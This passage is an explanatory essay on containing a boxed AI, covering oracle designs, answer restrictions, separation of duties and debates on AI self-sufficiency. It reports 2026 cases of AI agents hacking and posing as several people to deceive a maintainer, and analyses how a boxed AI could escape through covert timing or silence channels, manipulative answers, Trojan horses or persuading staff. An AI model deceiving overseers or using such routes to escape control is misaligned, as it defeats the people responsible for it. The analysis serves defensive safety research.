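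Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking better than it fits the false identities. A request to find data on a simulated network doesn't obviously call for lying to a stranger, and some of the agents had a proper route available. Hobbhahn is right that the pattern is persistent, but a habit of taking unauthorised routes to an assigned goal is very different from having a hidden goal. In separate tests that looked directly for hidden sabotage, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. These results are reassuring, but the same doubt about test awareness applies, as AISI itself notes.

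AI systems have tried to deceive people outside the laboratory, using internet access that AISI provided on purpose and Anthropic's partner provided by accident. No model in these cases gained that access by misleading a gatekeeper. The agents in AISI's test didn't try to break out of their secure environment, and all of them were working on tasks that people had set.

The July agent relied most on appearing to the maintainer as several independent people who agreed with one another. A boxed system couldn't do this, because the six employees know that everything on the terminal comes from one machine. They can also compare what it told each of them. But the machine has given them good answers for a year, which is a reason to trust it, while the maintainer had no reason to trust a stranger's code.

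The absence of a treacherous turn so far offers little reassurance, because a successful pretence would leave nothing in the record until it ended. The open misbehaviour of current models is better evidence against one. Mythos 5 wrote out its plans where its testers could read them and often conceded the harm when they asked, and a system carefully protecting a good reputation wouldn't have done either.

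The 2026 cases do suggest a less dramatic danger in the locked room, which is that the system could deceive people without wanting to escape. Suppose the company asks its system for a scheduling program that will pass a safety review, but the system can't build in a safeguard the program needs. If it behaves as Mythos 5 did, it may find reasons to think the missing safeguard doesn't matter and tell the reviewers that the program is safe.

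## How much does it help to restrict what the AI may say?

To persuade reviewers that a missing safeguard doesn't matter, the system has to write them an argument. Suppose the company changes the terminal to show only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The system can no longer write an argument, an offer, a threat or a program. But it can still answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and the six employees may act on that answer.

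### Counting the possible answers

A hostile system will give whichever answer leads people to react the way it prefers. If it can give only three answers, it can choose among at most three reactions, and the staff can consider each one before they ask the question. They can't do this if the system may write a full page of text, because there are too many possible pages to consider.

Information theory measures this freedom in bits. A choice among *N* possible answers carries at most log2(*N*) bits, so one answer from the list of three carries at most about 1.58 bits. Twenty such answers carry at most about 31.7 bits, because there are 3^20, or roughly 3.5 billion, possible sequences. A page of 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits even at one bit per character, a common estimate for ordinary English. At that rate, the number of different pages the system could write would have more than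 900 digits.

Suppose one message in a trillion would lead an employee into a disastrous decision. If people pick three messages at random and the AI may send only those, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most three in a trillion. But if the AI can write any page it likes, a huge number of the possible pages would be disastrous, and it only has to find one. The comparison isn't perfect, because an allowed answer such as "yes" is not a random message, and what it leads people to do depends on what they asked.

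### Small answers to large questions

The number of bits measures how many outcomes the system can choose among, not how much each one matters. A single "yes" to installing a program on every company computer could do more harm than 20 pages about office stationery.

Commenters on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 forum post by Simon Fischer, argued about how much harm one bit can do. One of them, gwern, imagined a plan for curing cancer in which the AI secretly controls a single choice between two respectable software components. The AI picks the one that people more often set up insecurely, and outsiders end up with a copy of the AI. Another commenter replied that this AI has far more than one bit. For example, if a plan contains 1,000 two-way choices and the AI can alter any one of them, it is choosing among 1,000 altered plans, which takes about 10 bits.

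The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it is reassuring only if people don't let the system make an important choice. With a yes-or-no terminal, the person who asks the question decides what the one-bit answer controls.

The system may also be able to send information through the timing of its reply. If it can choose when to reply, and the staff can tell which of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute window the reply arrived in, the delay carries up to 9.2 bits, almost six times as much as the answer. Lampson's covert channels worked in much the same way. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a simple fix, which is to accept an answer only during the first ten minutes and always pass on the result after exactly ten.

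It is harder to stop the system from communicating through silence. Even if software checks every answer, the system can send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer. A commenter on Fischer's post wondered whether an AI could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", and answered "maybe". Sending a kilobyte this way would take about 8,000 questions.

### What each restriction weakens

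*Thinking inside the box* describes restrictions such as narrow questions, short answers, system resets between questions, and independent readers. These counter different ways the AI might gain control.

| Restriction | What it weakens | What it leaves largely alone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | Trojan horses, because the answer has less room for anything nobody asked for | Deceit, and also manipulation and bribery unless the answers are short |
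| Short answers | Manipulation, bribery, and Trojan horses inside programs or designs | Deceit, and recommendations with a hidden purpose |
| Resets | Manipulation or bribery that builds up over several conversations, and deceit that depends on remembering earlier lies | Anything that a single answer can do, including a Trojan horse |
| Independent readers | Manipulation and bribery of one person, and deceit that some reader can catch | Trojan horses and false answers that none of the readers can detect |

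Limiting the AI to short answers has the best experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when its messages were slower and shorter. Those messages still contained whole sentences, so a one-word limit should weaken persuasion much further. It would do little to prevent deceit, because a one-word answer can still be false.

A reset erases the system's memory of the employees, but the employees still remember a year of good answers and may trust the system just as much as before. They also undo the reset if they paste an old conversation into a new question.

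Independent readers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three readers misses a bad answer 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of bad answers involve a subject that none of them understands, at least 5% will get past everyone, 50 times as many. Adding a fourth reader with the same training would barely change this.

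*Thinking inside the box* points out that even a run of "undetermined" answers could influence events. Suppose the company asks about 20 delivery plans and gets "undetermined" every time. The staff might abandon all 20, or they might decide that the system needs more data, longer answers or an internet connection. They can't easily tell whether the system doesn't know or is withholding an answer.

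As a precaution, the company can include some questions whose answers it already knows. It can also decide in advance what to do after a run of refusals, so that it doesn't set policy out of frustration. Fischer saw a similar danger in a scheme where people relax a safety condition each time an AI fails to produce an answer. Comparing several different AIs would help, but not if they all withheld answers for the same reason.

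### Choosing from a list

In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two oracle designs that they argued would be safe and useful even if the oracle were superintelligent. The simpler one, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks its answer from a list that people have written. At the end of a fixed period, called an episode, its operators reward it according to how good the answer turned out to be.

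For example, suppose a charity has a million research proposals and can't tell which is best. It asks the oracle to name one team, picks a second team at random and funds both for a year. The oracle's reward is 1 if its team does better than the random one and 0 otherwise. Even this "low-bandwidth" answer carries about 20 bits because it is a choice from a million, which is more than twelve answers from the list of three combined.

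The oracle's answer can still affect the result. It might name a team that will do well mainly because being chosen attracts good staff. But the charity has limited the damage by listing only teams it was willing to fund. This protection depends mainly on every listed option being safe, which is much easier to establish for 20 options than for a million.

The items also have to be safe in combination. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The design therefore suits questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time.

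### Rewarding only unread answers

The second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can write much longer answers because its safety depends on how it is rewarded for them. It is meant to address the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

The company asks a question, and the oracle puts its answer in a sealed file. A random device then decides whether anyone will read it. In a small share of cases, perhaps 1%, it erases the answer as far as people are concerned. Only an automatic scoring system sees the file, and it compares the forecast with what later happens. In the other 99% of cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero, whatever happens. If *a* is the forecast and *x* is the result, one possible rule is

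reward = 1 − (*a* − *x*)² if nobody reads the answer, and 0 if somebody does

When the supplier's customers panic at a bad forecast, an ordinary oracle can score perfectly by predicting that either 10% or 80% of them will leave. Suppose 12% would leave if there were no forecast. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when no forecast is published, so its best answer is 12%. If the company publishes that answer, 10% of customers leave, so the forecast is slightly wrong but doesn't cause a panic.

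*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works. The oracle would gain by influencing the world only when its answer goes unread, and an unread answer gives it no way to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the world where the answer goes unread, so the oracle has no incentive to change the actual one.

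People sometimes want a forecast so that they can act on it and make it wrong. When they ask about future risks, for example, the best outcome is that they prevent them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well the model represents a world in which no one reads them.

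A counterfactual oracle is useful only for questions where a machine can score the answer and the outcome when nobody reads it is informative. But it can do more than forecast. Armstrong ran a contest for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle, and according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to have it predict what people would have produced by doing the work themselves. The company could ask for the report that its staff would write after studying the warehouse for a month. In the 1% of cases where nobody reads the answer, the staff spend the month and write the report, and software scores the oracle's version by how close it is to theirs. In the other 99%, the staff get the oracle's version at once.

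### Where the reward can fail

An oracle that cared about its accuracy over many questions would have a reason to manipulate people. *Oracle AI*, the forum's guide to the subject, describes Yudkowsky's argument that even a system whose only goal is correct beliefs could benefit from more computing power and resources. It could also gain by getting people to ask easier questions. Both 2017 designs therefore assume that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question.

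Training may not produce a system that does. Suppose the oracle values the full reward for accuracy at 1, but also has some other aim, and steering its readers towards that aim is worth *G*. It doesn't know whether anyone will read its answer. If the chance of erasure is *e*, an honest answer is worth *e* and a manipulative one is worth (1 − *e*) × *G*, assuming the manipulative one earns nothing for accuracy. Manipulation is the better choice if

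*G* > *e* / (1 − *e*)

When the company erases 1% of answers, *G* only has to exceed about 0.01, so even a very weak second aim would be enough. Erasing half of them raises the threshold to 1 but wastes those answers. The low-bandwidth oracle has an advantage here because a short list limits the damage whatever the system's aims are. An operator could also combine the designs by having a counterfactual oracle choose from a list.

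The scoring software is another weak point. Nobody can check an unread answer for an attack on the software, so it has to withstand the AI without human help. Commenters on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* disagreed about how serious this was. One said the design just moves the difficulty to building a machine the AI can't manipulate. Another answered that a simple measure of the distance between the forecast and the result might be too basic to hack.

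Commenters also worried that the oracle would learn too slowly. With 1,500 questions a year and 1% of its answers erased, it would get only 15 scored answers a year. Treating the rest as zeros could teach it the wrong lesson. They suggested skipping those answers in training and giving the oracle most of its ability beforehand.

Using several counterfactual oracles can bring back the original problem. Suppose ten companies each ask their own oracle about the same supplier, and each independently erases 1% of its oracle's answers before anyone reads them. When one company erases an answer, people almost certainly still read at least one of the other nine. Each oracle therefore earns its reward for predicting what happens after people read other oracles' forecasts, and all ten might learn to predict the panic that the others cause. The companies could prevent this by sharing one random device,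 so that all ten answers are erased together, but they would have to know about each other.

A comment on *Oracle paper* suggests that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles chose earlier. If it gives an answer designed to get oracles released, it may think it more likely that another one has already escaped and will free it before its episode ends. It might therefore give such an answer even if it cares only about the current episode. An oracle that considers only what its answer *causes* wouldn't reason this way, but nobody knows how to guarantee that training will produce one.

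### Could "yes" and "no" spell out a plan?

In March 2020 a forum user called aiiixiii posted "A Proof Against Oracle AI", which argues that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could be dangerous if people ask enough questions. The argument is an informal sketch, unlike the impossibility theorem that other researchers have proved about containment. In its scenario, the oracle answers correctly until people trust it, then works out a procedure that would achieve its own goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, so the oracle can encode its procedure in a series of yes-or-no answers. People who trust the oracle eventually carry out the procedure.

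The claim about strings is correct. A 10,000-bit procedure would need 10,000 answers, which would take nearly seven years at 1,500 questions a year. But a string in the company's records does nothing until someone decodes it and acts on it. One commenter asked why anyone would ask an oracle for something bit by bit. Another replied that a person who wanted a forbidden program might do that to get around the limit. This is a good reason to control who asks the questions, but that person would already be trying to defeat the restriction, so the oracle wouldn't need to manipulate anyone.

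The oracle also can't choose its answers freely, because it risks exposure if it lies when the staff can check. Suppose they can check 1,400 of the year's 1,500 yes-or-no answers. The other 100 still allow 2^100, or about 10^30, different sequences, but the company chose the questions and can consider how it would act on each answer.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The oracle can influence the company without spelling anything out, because people base decisions on its answers. Suppose the company asks ten questions about suppliers, each with two almost equally good options. There are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the oracle could choose the one that leaves the company most dependent on its advice, while keeping each answer easy to defend.

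Another suggestion from the comments was to plan all the questions in advance and show the oracle no reaction. This stops one answer from influencing the next question, but the staff can't follow up on a surprising answer. Planning ahead wouldn't help with the suppliers if the company already knew which ten questions it wanted to ask, and someone would still have to look at the ten decisions together.

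### Longer answers with less freedom

An AI can give a long answer without having much choice about its content. Christiano described a way to get a mathematical proof out of AIs that may each send only one bit. Each AI gives its proof to a filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid and meets a stated condition. The operators first ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until an AI succeeds. They then ask for a proof of that length starting with 0, and determine the remaining symbols the same way, using a new AI for each question. They end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no AI has picked it.

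This takes about two questions per bit of the proof. Christiano estimated that a more advanced method could extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions.

But the filter can check only the proofs it receives, so an AI could falsely claim that it couldn't find one. A series of such claims could steer the search towards a proof that contains a harmful message. Christiano relied on severe punishment to prevent this. Commenters replied that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, with some accepting punishment so that a later one could escape. Christiano eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

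In Fischer's post, people instead add a random condition that rules out most answers. Suppose a task has a trillion acceptable programs, a million of which are dangerous. A condition that only one program in a billion meets would leave about 1,000 acceptable programs, with at most a 0.1% chance that any of them is dangerous. The AI can still choose among those 1,000, but its choice carries only about 10 bits of information, however long the programs are.

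In practice nobody knows how many programs are dangerous. Gwern objected that insecure plans are common, since leaving out one precaution can make a plan insecure, and that a random condition can't remove a fault most candidates share. Fischer replied that ordinary security faults should be much easier to deal with than a superintelligent opponent. This is probably right for a scheduling program. For a very ambitious task, where most working solutions might be dangerous, the method offers little protection, and Fischer recommended against using it there.

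Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes these restrictions almost as far as they can go. In a dialogue with Bob, Alice reduces an oracle to a machine that looks for proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof, outputs a single 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with the proof still inside. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless, because researchers trying to make AI safe hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need. If Alice lets the oracle suggest theorems, it regains a rich channel for influencing the researchers.

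Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is provable, and says the machine could greatly advance mathematics. But Bob asks whether the oracle could save the world, which is a very high standard. A company could still benefit from asking whether any delivery schedule would cost less than £1 million a year. A program would check the cost of whatever schedule the AI found. The company wouldn't see the schedule, but from a "yes" its planners would know that a cheaper one was worth looking for.

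## What can it achieve if every effect must pass through human hands?

A boxed AI with no physical foothold can affect the outside world only if a person acts on its output or sets a machine to do so. If an oracle answers that a cheaper delivery schedule exists, the planners still have to find it and the drivers still have to follow it. A longer answer would leave the planners less to work out, but somebody would still have to act on it.

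The case for a limit is that large projects take many steps, and the system needs people to cooperate at each one. If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The system also needs people to keep supplying electricity and replacing broken parts. If it tells people different stories, it must keep them from comparing what they were told, which gets harder as the plan grows. Six people form 15 pairs who might talk to each other, and 60 people form 1,770.

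The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each person has only a 95% chance of cooperating. People rarely refuse a request that looks like ordinary work, and if each of the 20 has a 99.9% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 98%. A Trojan horse also doesn't need conflicting stories, since everyone can truthfully say they are building a better bulldozer. Involving many people therefore protects the company only if at least one of them has a reason to refuse and recognises it.

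Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, considered physical isolation reasonably easy to achieve. This is plausible, because a computer with no network connection and no machinery can't acquire either by itself. But isolation limits only what the system does directly, and the dispute is about what people do on its behalf.

### Alice as arms and legs

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that isolation is easy, since builders could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. But they object that nobody would get anything out of such a system. In their example, once a gatekeeper named Alice carries out steps she doesn't understand to build what the AI has designed, she effectively serves as its arms and legs.

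The comparison works well if Alice follows instructions reliably and nobody who understands the instructions is checking them. People often follow instructions reliably at work. A technician can assemble a circuit board from a drawing without knowing what each component is for. Normally an engineer does know, but if the board is part of an invention beyond human ability, perhaps nobody does.

Relying on Alice works much less well if the AI needs her for a long time, because she has more chances to refuse. If its machine takes her two years to build and does nothing until it is finished, she might quit, run out of money or become suspicious in the twentieth month, leaving the AI with an unfinished machine. Installing a program takes only a minute, and the program may have done everything the AI wanted by the time she has doubts.

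The exception is a long project that ends with a physical foothold. If Alice spent two years on an automated plant that could run, power and repair itself, the AI would need her only until the plant opened. But she would also need help from suppliers, electricians, building inspectors and a power company, and some of these people have the job of asking what the building is for. The AI would depend on human help throughout construction, but this would protect people only if one of those involved worked out what the finished plant could do.

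Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligent system would find a shorter route, such as something small that one person could make in a week and that would then finish the work without human help. Nobody can rule this out. But it is a claim about what physics and chemistry allow, and calling Alice a pair of arms doesn't show that it's true. If no such route exists, the AI has to work through people who take days to respond, can ask questions and may stop before the work is finished.

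Alice's power to refuse would matter less if the AI were not trying to get around her. *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (Bess, 2022) contrasts today's narrow AI, which people can easily control, with future general systems that would act as agents with many human-like capabilities. Bess favours the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to give a machine the single goal of satisfying human preferences and make sure it is never completely certain what they are. Such a machine would have a reason to accept Alice's refusal, because the refusal would be evidence about what people want. The proposal provides no protection if training produces a system with different goals.

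### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The most detailed argument that dependence on the physical world limits an AI comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, divides a system's ability to affect the world into three parts:

competence = *I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*

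Each letter stands for a score between 0 and 1. *I* is intelligence, in the narrow sense of choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right. *K* is relevant knowledge that the system can use, and *C* is control, meaning all the actions the system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access.

The first term represents new discoveries put into practice. The second represents following known procedures, which takes knowledge and control but little intelligence. The third is control alone. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship and does enormous harm without understanding economics or engineering.

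Every term contains *C*, so the formula equals *C* × (1 + *K* + *I* × *K*). A boxed system with perfect intelligence, a knowledge score of 0.8 and a control score of 0.02 would have a competence of 0.02 × 2.6, or about 0.05. An official with scores of 0.3 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.5 for control would have about 0.83, roughly 16 times as much.

Luuk argues that knowledge matters by pointing to Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity without centuries of other people's mathematics and measurements. The argument for control is that a system unable to act or communicate has no effect, however much it knows.

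These are good reasons to include all three factors, but they don't settle how to combine them. Luuk chose the simplest formula that met the requirements and describes it as an accounting device rather than a measured law. The result that halving control halves competence, while removing all intelligence reduces it by a third at most, follows from that choice. The formula also describes a system at one moment. A boxed AI could use its intelligence to raise its control score, for example by persuading the head of the group to approve an internet connection, and the formula doesn't show how easily it could do that.

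### Six conditions for a rapid catastrophe

To deal with changes over time, Luuk sets out a chain of six conditions. Together they would be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe.
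5. The knowledge and control together make it capable of causing one.
6. It uses this capability harmfully, and soon.

Luuk mainly disputes the third and fourth conditions. New knowledge about the physical world requires experiments, which often take months or years. In drug development, making a compound takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A system that relied on reasoning might still have to wait for experiments to confirm its conclusions. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but no experiment detected it until 2012.

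Luuk accepts that a system might already have enough knowledge to skip the third condition. For example, a machine capable of causing a catastrophe might already exist, with only a password or a signature preventing its use. The outcome would then depend entirely on the fourth condition, and therefore on how well people guarded that machine.

The chain describes one way for a catastrophe to happen, and Luuk notes that others could be slower or accidental. A boxed AI that behaved perfectly for three years to earn an internet connection, for example, would take too long to meet the fourth condition, but it would still have the connection. Breaking the chain gives people time to notice a problem, but this helps only if they are looking for one.

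### What the simulation adds

Luuk tested the argument with a simulated agent that has to work through 100 hypotheses. Some improve its abilities and some don't, and it can test certain ones only after confirming others. In the harder scenarios, Luuk added 900 useless hypotheses. Luuk defines intelligence as the probability that the agent picks the most useful hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. A "regular" agent has an intelligence of 0.1, a superintelligent one 0.9 and a perfect one 1. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long.

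If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses are useful, an agent with intelligence *β* picks a useful one with probability

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

When 1% of hypotheses are useful, this gives 90.1% for the superintelligent agent and 10.9% for the regular one, so the superintelligent agent finds useful hypotheses about 8.3 times as fast. As *r* approaches zero, its advantage approaches 9 (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it.

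A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Luuk represented *chokepoints*, steps that can't happen without separate approval, with ten hypotheses that many others depend on. Each of these takes 20 times as long as usual to test in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time over 100 runs that each agent took to make every improvement it could reach.

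| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect agent | Superintelligent agent's advantage over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

In the digital case, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long, but the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. The regular agent already spent most of its time on useless tests, so waiting for approval added proportionately less. The superintelligent agent wasted very little time and left the slow approvals until last, so it had no other work to do while it waited.

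This result is useful to anyone designing a box, but reducing the agent's advantage doesn't make the box safe. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished in 51.5 units, well ahead of a regular agent that faced none. If a unit is a minute, the chokepoints delayed the superintelligent agent by 41 minutes. To make the box safe, they would need to be far slower or involve people who sometimes refuse. Luuk's chokepoints only cause delays. Real ones can be stronger, because a person may refuse, or weaker, because the system may persuade that person to let it through.

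The difference between 9.4 and 902 units mostly reflects Luuk's decision to make physical tests 100 times as long, although the physical scenario also had more complicated interactions between hypotheses. If better equipment cut each physical test from 100 units to 10, the perfect agent would need about 90 units. The simulation shows what follows if physical experiments are slow, but it isn't evidence that they are slow.

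The simulation also caps the value of intelligence by definition, because nothing can pick the best hypothesis more than 100% of the time, so no agent can be more than ten times as good as the regular one. But a brilliant scientist might also invent an experiment that answers 50 questions at once, or a theory that makes the experiment unnecessary. Luuk correctly replies that a new method needs testing too, but people need to validate a better microscope only once before using it thousands of times. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out.

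Luuk lists other omissions, including competition between developers, results that build on one another, projects that combine existing knowledge with experiments, and discoveries made by reasoning alone. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the argument, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

Despite these objections, it probably still shows that an AI could be far better than people at research and yet make slow progress if each experiment takes a year. When the agents started with most of the knowledge they needed and had no useless hypotheses to sort through, the superintelligent one was only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the regular agent got slower. The superintelligent agent's own time rose slightly, from 12.2 units to 13.1.

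### Dividing the authority to say yes

According to Luuk, how control is structured limits what an AI can gain through social engineering, or manipulating people into granting access. If no one person can grant an important permission, an AI gains very little by persuading or bribing one person. The main safeguard is *separation of duties*, which splits a decision between people with different jobs who check different things.

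The locked room could be set up so that the head of the group can't approve an internet connection alone. A network engineer from another department would have to install the cable, and a security officer would have to unlock the cabinet with a physical key. The system never talks to either of them, so it would have to win them over through the head of the group.

That protection disappears if all three rely on the same information. The head might ask the system to draft the request, and the engineer and the security officer might approve it because it is well written and answers all their questions. All three would then be relying on the AI's argument. The second and third approvals are useful only if they rest on facts that the system didn't supply.

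The approvals must also come from real people. In the July 2026 incident, the human maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. If the project had accepted any change with three supporters, the agent could have met that requirement with its false identities. Luuk therefore recommends checking identities independently as well as dividing authority, and using hardware keys or approvals through a separate channel.

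Separation of duties covers only the actions that someone thought to list. Connecting the AI to the internet would be on the list, but installing a new scheduling program might not be, so the AI could get one installed without anyone requesting a dangerous permission. Luuk's claim is therefore much stronger for manipulation and bribery than for Trojan horses.

Approvals also cost money. If a second person spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the 1,500 answers the six employees receive in a year, this would take 500 hours, a little under a third of a full-time job. The company could easily afford that. But if it replaced the terminal with an agent that took 1,500 actions an hour, nobody could review each one, and managers would be tempted to remove the approvals. Luuk expects this commercial pressure and has no remedy for it.

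### When nothing physical is needed

Luuk makes an explicit exception for purely digital activity. When a system can test an idea by running a program, it can make thousands of attempts in the time a laboratory needs for one. If its planned actions are also digital, such as moving money or reconfiguring rented computers, it could finish before anybody reacts. Chokepoints that work after the event, such as a weekly audit, would come too late to stop it.

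A system can get far in mathematics without physical experiments. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, for example, needed no laboratory. But Luuk notes that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it.

A boxed AI starts outside this exception because its outputs have to go through a person. It could still benefit from fast testing inside the box, such as by trying thousands of versions of a program before showing one to the staff. Once an employee installs that program on a networked computer, the program can act at digital speed without further help. The AI may need the employee to act only once, and the employee might not know how much depends on that step.

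Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop" by making important digital actions wait for something physical, such as two people turning keys. This seems sensible for a few critical actions, but it would be useless for a payment system that handles thousands of transactions a second, which would need automatic limits instead.

Some critics go further and claim that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent attacker would find. Luuk concedes that if they are right, restricting control is ultimately futile and safety depends on giving AI good goals. But the attacker would have to find the flaw, have enough access to exploit it and finish before anyone responded. How hard that is depends on the system's surroundings, and a superintelligent system that could do it easily in an ordinary office network might find it impossible in a room with no cables.

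### How soon could AI do without people?

Even an AI that had escaped from its box would depend on people for now. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars. They discussed how long it will be before AI systems are *self-sufficient*, meaning that the systems have enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died.

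Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. They disagree about several practical matters.

One open question is whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra leans towards thinking that brains are the main problem. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful, perhaps quite suddenly.

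Lee also emphasises durability. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is nearly worthless. He has seen this kind of practical obstacle before, with a small delivery robot he wrote about six years earlier. It worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

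Another possible obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

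Cotra's reply is convincing for chip factories, where automation would pay well, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable jobs that chips and power stations also depend on. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles and crawl through small spaces to connect cables. He suggests that robots might do 99% of a job, with a person on site for the remaining 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on this remaining work, much as one language model learned to write essays, answer history questions and program.

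She also considers a route in which superintelligent systems direct people and robots to develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doubts that this would happen quickly but doesn't rule it out. If it did, counting humanoid robots would give no warning.

### From tens of millions to a few hundred

An AI would need much more to be self-sufficient than to have a physical foothold. The automated plant would count as a foothold, but it might still need replacement chips from a factory on another continent. An AI could therefore gain a foothold, and do serious harm with it, long before it could survive without people. Even if Lee is right about 50 years, people may not be safe for that long.

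Cotra focuses more on how many people an AI population would need along the way. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions. She also describes an intermediate stage in which unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of workers, partly because they would have to be in so many places. If an AI needed something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody would have to be there.

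The number of workers an AI needs matters because small groups are easier to control. Nobody could secretly coerce or bribe 10 million workers. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small number of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Clark similarly concludes in *Import AI 462* that progress towards self-sufficient AI implicitly measures how much bargaining power humans are losing.

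But most of the people an AI needs couldn't stop it on their own. The miner in Chile doesn't know which computers will use the copper, and an engineer at a power station can't cut off one hostile system without cutting off a city. These people would have to learn that something was wrong, agree about it and accept the consequences of stopping work. The six employees are far better placed because they can unplug one computer. Human bargaining power over a boxed AI therefore depends more on the few people who could switch it off today than on the tens of millions who keep it running in the long term.

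### More robots and faster laboratories

Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number of humanoid robots, and it is rising quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, over five times as many as a year earlier. 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports this count and a forecast of more than 750,000 a year by 2030. These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates for the same six months ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

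Most of these robots aren't doing the work that an AI would need. IDC found that 69% went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data for robots. That share was down from 83.8% in 2025, so other uses are growing. But Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to shops, theme parks and public venues, and a robot that greets theme park visitors is very far from being able to repair a power station.

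IDC's forecast implies that annual robot shipments will nearly double each year. If they start at 50,000 in 2026 and double every year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in 2036, close to Cotra's ten years, and a billion in 2040. If each robot lasted only a week, there wouldn't be 100 million working at once until about 2043, a delay of only about seven years. The bigger problem, and the one behind Lee's scepticism, is that few companies would keep buying robots that broke every week, so the doubling would probably stop.

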